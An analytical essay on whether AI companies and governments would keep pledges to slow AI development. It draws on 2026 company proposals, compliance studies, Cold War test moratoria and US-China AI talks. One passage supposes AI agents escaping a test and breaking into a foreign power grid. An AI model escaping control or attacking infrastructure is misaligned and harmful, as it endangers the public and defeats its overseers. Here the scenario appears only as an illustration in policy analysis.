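In an essay on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross, measured partly by perplexity. His boss, Sam Altman, backed him. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes Altman as calling the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Altman linked the proposal to the White House accord, in which the companies had agreed to establish safety standards.

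Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reported that, a day after OpenAI proposed common limits for large AI companies, no agreement had been signed and no other laboratory had publicly replied. Microsoft then published a comparable score for one of its models. Anthropic and Google apparently had not published theirs by 30 November, when Mowshowitz urged them to do so. Securities law may have kept Anthropic quiet.

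On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals. Besides its delayed training run and 14-day wait, Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues and building highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called these first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed law, which the company hoped "to formalize over time".

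Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for industry standards. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, with limits that could rise as safety improves. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. Anews reports that Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment.

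OpenAI named no measurement that would show when a model threatens human control, so a rival couldn't tell whether the company had broken that last pledge. The pledge does sound like the strongest of the year, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The article also mentions a more modest promise, that OpenAI will keep publishing its perplexity scores over time. Outsiders can check this promise, and they will notice if OpenAI stops when the scores become embarrassing.

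OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that the industry needs a common rule, but they favour different ones. OpenAI wants limits based on perplexity and other evaluations. Anthropic has said it prefers to test capabilities directly, though Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. Anthropic also wants a compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor, and OpenAI announced no such wait in its essay of the same day. Each company could honestly promise to slow down under its own rule and never meet the other's condition, a problem climate negotiators also had at Kyoto.

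OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. A company in a stag hunt, which prefers restraint as long as others show it too, would say this, but so could a company that was trying to win a race and hoped to slow its rivals down.

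### How companies kept promises that did not depend on rivals

Studies of ordinary safety promises give a rough base rate for how often AI developers keep their pledges. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, help people find vulnerabilities and label AI-generated content, but none of the eight commitments was to slow down.

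Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

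These scores measure what companies disclose, not how likely they are to keep a promise. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and one that overstates its safeguards may score well. The scores also depend on how Wang and colleagues interpreted vague commitments. The low score on security is still a bad sign for a rival, because that promise is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check, as is a promise to slow internal research.

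The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are closer to a pledge of restraint. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

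Twelve of the 20 developers eventually published a framework. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and it took about six months to publish the revised version it had promised within three. Writing a framework is cheap for a company that trains frontier models, so 60 per cent is a poor rate. But the eight that published nothing were mostly smaller or less advanced developers, and all the leading American ones published a framework.

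*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the results. It grades all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to specify the capability level at which they would pause development.

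The grades cover what companies had written, not what they did afterwards, and a company can run its models more carefully than its written policies suggest. The finding about pauses still matters because it concerns the wording of the promises. The signatories had promised to stop in the extreme case, but most never defined that case precisely enough for anyone to tell when it had arrived, so a company could keep its promise without ever pausing if it never acknowledged that the promise applied.

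Companies and their critics also disagreed about whether pledges had been kept. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. Companies and critics will find it much harder to agree on whether a company slowed its AI development than on whether it published a document on time.

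In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. The team responsible for this research dissolved in May 2024 after its two leaders left. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the matter, the team never got close to that share and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. The company could have made up the difference later, but the episode suggests that safety promises are less reliable when they compete with products for chips.

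### How little so short a record can settle

The table includes only two promises that clearly became burdensome, OpenAI's on computing power and Anthropic's on pausing, and neither was kept. Two failures don't show that developers usually break burdensome promises. Even if they kept 70 per cent of them, two in a row would be broken 9 times in 100. Likewise, if three companies all kept a pledge to slow down, the true rate of keeping such pledges could still be as low as 37 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit). The cases also aren't independent, since the same few companies compete in the same market and watch one another.

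These promises are also not a random sample. Companies choose what to promise, and a company that expects to break a pledge may word it so loosely that nobody can prove it was broken. A rival therefore shouldn't use Wang and colleagues' average of 53 per cent as its estimate of *p*. The average comes from 16 companies, many of which don't train frontier models, and from promises that mostly didn't threaten anyone's lead.

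Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic supplied its original training date and its count of security fixes, and OpenAI supplied the account of the competitive disadvantage from its pause. Self-reporting probably makes the companies' record look better than it is, because a company has more reason to announce a promise it kept than one it quietly dropped. But it can also hide good conduct, such as when a company protects its weights and keeps the details secret.

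It is even harder to know what companies would have done without their pledges. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the week Altman told staff OpenAI might slow down, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. Some slowdown might have come anyway. The November proposals followed sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which The Straits Times, in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, expects to renew efforts to regulate AI. A company that expects regulation has a reason to propose its own version whether or not it wants to slow down.

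Anthropic's original policy may also have done some good before the company broke its promise. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, because falling behind on them would have halted training, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. If that is right, the promise changed behaviour for more than two years without causing a pause. A rival that watched only for pauses would have missed this effect, but it would still have been right to doubt that Anthropic would stop when it had a lot to lose by stopping.

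## What states pledged and what they then did

AI developers have never had to act on a pledge to slow down if rivals do, but states have tested similar pledges about weapons. In the best-documented cases, governments said publicly what would release them from a promise, and their rivals closely watched what they did next.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons but would be free to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The pledge therefore required almost no sacrifice, and a government that meant to keep testing could have made it just as easily. The United States and Britain continued their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own on 30 September.

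President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to suspend US tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain made a similar promise. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, which released the United States from its pledge. Applying the condition strictly would have ended the moratorium in its first week, but Eisenhower continued the suspension, and the Soviet Union held no further tests for almost three years.

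The promises became looser. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but said it would give notice first. The Soviet Union had said that it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests among its reasons. It held more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

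The Soviet explosions were easy to detect, but the Americans had missed the months of preparation. The United States tested underground within about two weeks but needed nearly eight months to begin a series in the atmosphere. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for a test that might never happen. An AI developer that slows down could have the same difficulty keeping researchers ready to restart.

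### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

Fifteen months later, on 10 June 1963, Kennedy offered another uninspected moratorium on narrower terms: the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Fallout from such tests drifts across borders, so nobody needed inspectors to check compliance. Both sides had also finished large series of atmospheric tests the previous winter, which made the promise easier to keep.

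In early July, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a complete ban. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the text in less than two weeks, and the treaty took effect in October. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated this exchange of gestures as a real-world test of the step-by-step approach Osgood had proposed. It is hard to tell how much the June promise contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had already given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement.

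The treaty took account of what had happened in 1961 by requiring a party to give three months' notice before it leaves. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on the understanding that the United States would keep its laboratories strong, continue to test underground and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy's original wording would have released the United States as soon as any other state tested, but the treaty survived because neither country was close to catching up with the two superpowers. The treaty also did little to slow weapons development. The United States held most of its tests after it, underground.

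### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States held more than 20 tests during the moratorium, but Gorbachev extended it several times. He ended it in February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of that year.

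American officials objected at first that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and that small underground explosions were hard to detect. The first objection weakened as the moratorium continued for more than 18 months, far longer than a convenient break between series. The second weakened after the Soviet government let American scientists working with a private environmental group install seismometers near its main test site in July 1986.

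This made Gorbachev's sincerity more believable without changing what the United States did. The Reagan administration held that the country had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its defence. If so, testing was its best action whatever the Soviet Union did, so no evidence about Soviet intentions could have persuaded it to stop. American testing ended only in 1992, after the Cold War, when Congress imposed a moratorium.

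### The reductions of 1991

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on Moscow to do the same but did not make these steps conditional on a Soviet response. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992.

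The two governments took thousands of weapons out of service without signing a treaty or arranging inspections. Allied governments could see American warheads leave their territory, but neither side could properly check what the other destroyed. American officials have said since 2004 that Russia did not entirely keep its pledges.

After the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, both governments feared losing control of scattered warheads, so they put speed ahead of verification. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Europe, dissolved. Each side would probably have wanted to remove many of them even if the other had done nothing, and each kept thousands of long-range warheads in case the other cheated. The closest equivalent in AI is protecting model weights from theft, which a developer wants to do anyway.

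### The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without requiring anything in return. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, states promised "never in any circumstances" to develop or stockpile them. The convention had no inspectors. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

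The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

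Perhaps 30,000 or more people worked on the programme. If each had independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it, the chance of at least one report would have been 95 per cent. Yet no well-placed insider came forward until 14 years after the convention began. Many employees didn't know the real purpose of their work, and those who did had good reason to fear the police. A state should therefore expect whistleblowers to be much less likely to reveal a rival's secret AI project in a closed society than in California.

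Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, said he had believed the Americans had their own secret programme. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet violation and corrected that belief.

### What AI has in common with these cases

| Case | Could the other side see a breach? | Harm from being cheated | Time needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Explosions yes, preparations no | Moderate | Two weeks underground, eight months in the atmosphere |
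| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Moderate | Months, fewer with standing preparations |
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | All but very small explosions | Moderate | Weeks |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low | Months to redeploy, longer to rebuild |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Hardly at all | Serious, but short of decisive | Years |

Large data centres are visible, as nuclear explosions were, but better algorithms and developers' internal use of new models are about as hard to detect from outside as Soviet work on anthrax was.

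In all five cases, a state that discovered it had been cheated still had a nuclear arsenal large enough to deter an attack. A rival with a decisive lead in AI might be able to threaten that arsenal, and recursive self-improvement could make the lead grow while the victim tried to catch up. A breach of an AI pledge may therefore be as easy to hide as the biological programme was, and the victim could lose more than it risked under any of these agreements. If AI capabilities grow more gradually, a state could recover from a breach as the United States did in 1961.

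An AI agreement modeled on the 1963 treaty might limit only the activity that rivals can see, perhaps the largest training runs. Such a limit could share the treaty's weakness, because companies could shift their effort to improving algorithms, just as the superpowers moved their tests underground.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other about AI

The American and Chinese governments made their first joint promise in this area in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, a Chinese government summary echoed the American wording, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in 2022, and an American official had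 urged China and Russia to match it. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that China agreed only after months of resistance.

Under Donald Trump, the governments began to discuss AI more broadly. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to the official summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

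Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would not always align, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

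Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions.

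The two accounts are compatible, but they give a rival little to hold either government to. Nobody has said what makes a military action "major", or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as involved. Either government could also later deny that it had promised anything.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The rules for the incident channel were still unsettled when the leaders met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and neither government appears to have published any rules since. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

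In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that all three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had jointly issued the same declaration in November 1985, while the United States continued nuclear testing during the Soviet moratorium.

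### What the two governments say about slowing down

As of early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have offered to slow AI development if the other did. When reporters asked Trump on 13 September whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology but said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

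His position on slowing down changed little over the next two months. Before Xi's September visit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports. At the time of the visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that he repeated that whoever wins the race wins.

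A rival has some reason to believe Trump when he says the United States will race, because a country that planned to race would normally pretend to be willing to slow down. But Trump was also speaking to American voters and investors, and may have exaggerated for them.

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The ministry also called for "open and inclusive" development (NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). In these quotes, the ministry criticises the tone of the debate and the rivalry behind it but does not say what China would do if the United States slowed down first, though many news reports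 described the response as a rejection of a slowdown.

Amodei had called both for cooperation and for keeping advanced chips from China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation could look like if Washington wanted its help with safety while restricting its computing power. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that China didn't need American permission to speed up or slow down. He also said that Xi sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

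The chip controls make a conditional pledge harder to negotiate. If both sides agreed to slow down equally, the leader's chip controls would slow the laggard further. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for verified restraint, but Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ.

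Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA believes that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. He told Forlini in September that any agreement was still "a long way" off, because the two countries had not agreed on the role of government, which models to test, or how to test them.

### Why a promise to warn is different from a promise to slow down

Washington and Beijing could keep every AI promise they have made to each other and still race as fast as possible.

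| Promise | What a government gives up | When the promise applies |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | Some secrecy | After an incident |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Very little | In a nuclear crisis |
| Keep humans involved in major military actions | Some speed in battle | In a conflict |
| Slow down AI development | Progress, and perhaps the lead | All the time |

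A warning can benefit both sides. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the Chinese electricity grid, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that this was an accident, and Beijing would want to avoid retaliating by mistake. But a government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, Washington would need to share evidence such as the agents' logs, which could reveal how the models work and where their safeguards failed.

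Human control of nuclear weapons is easier still to promise, since no leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval. The wider promise about military action involves a sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. The Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Neither plan necessarily breaks the Shenzhen understanding, but each gives the government behind it a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

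Neither government can learn from this how fast the other will build its next model. Bessent likewise said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Ten days after Kennedy's speech in June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline for use in a crisis. The hotline made a misunderstanding less likely but did not limit how many nuclear weapons either side built. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in 1986.

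The dialogue could still make a later pledge to slow down more credible if both governments concluded from shared test results and incident reports that racing was more dangerous than they had assumed. Common testing methods would also help them write a condition that both could check. As of early December, neither government appears to have published anything from the exchange.
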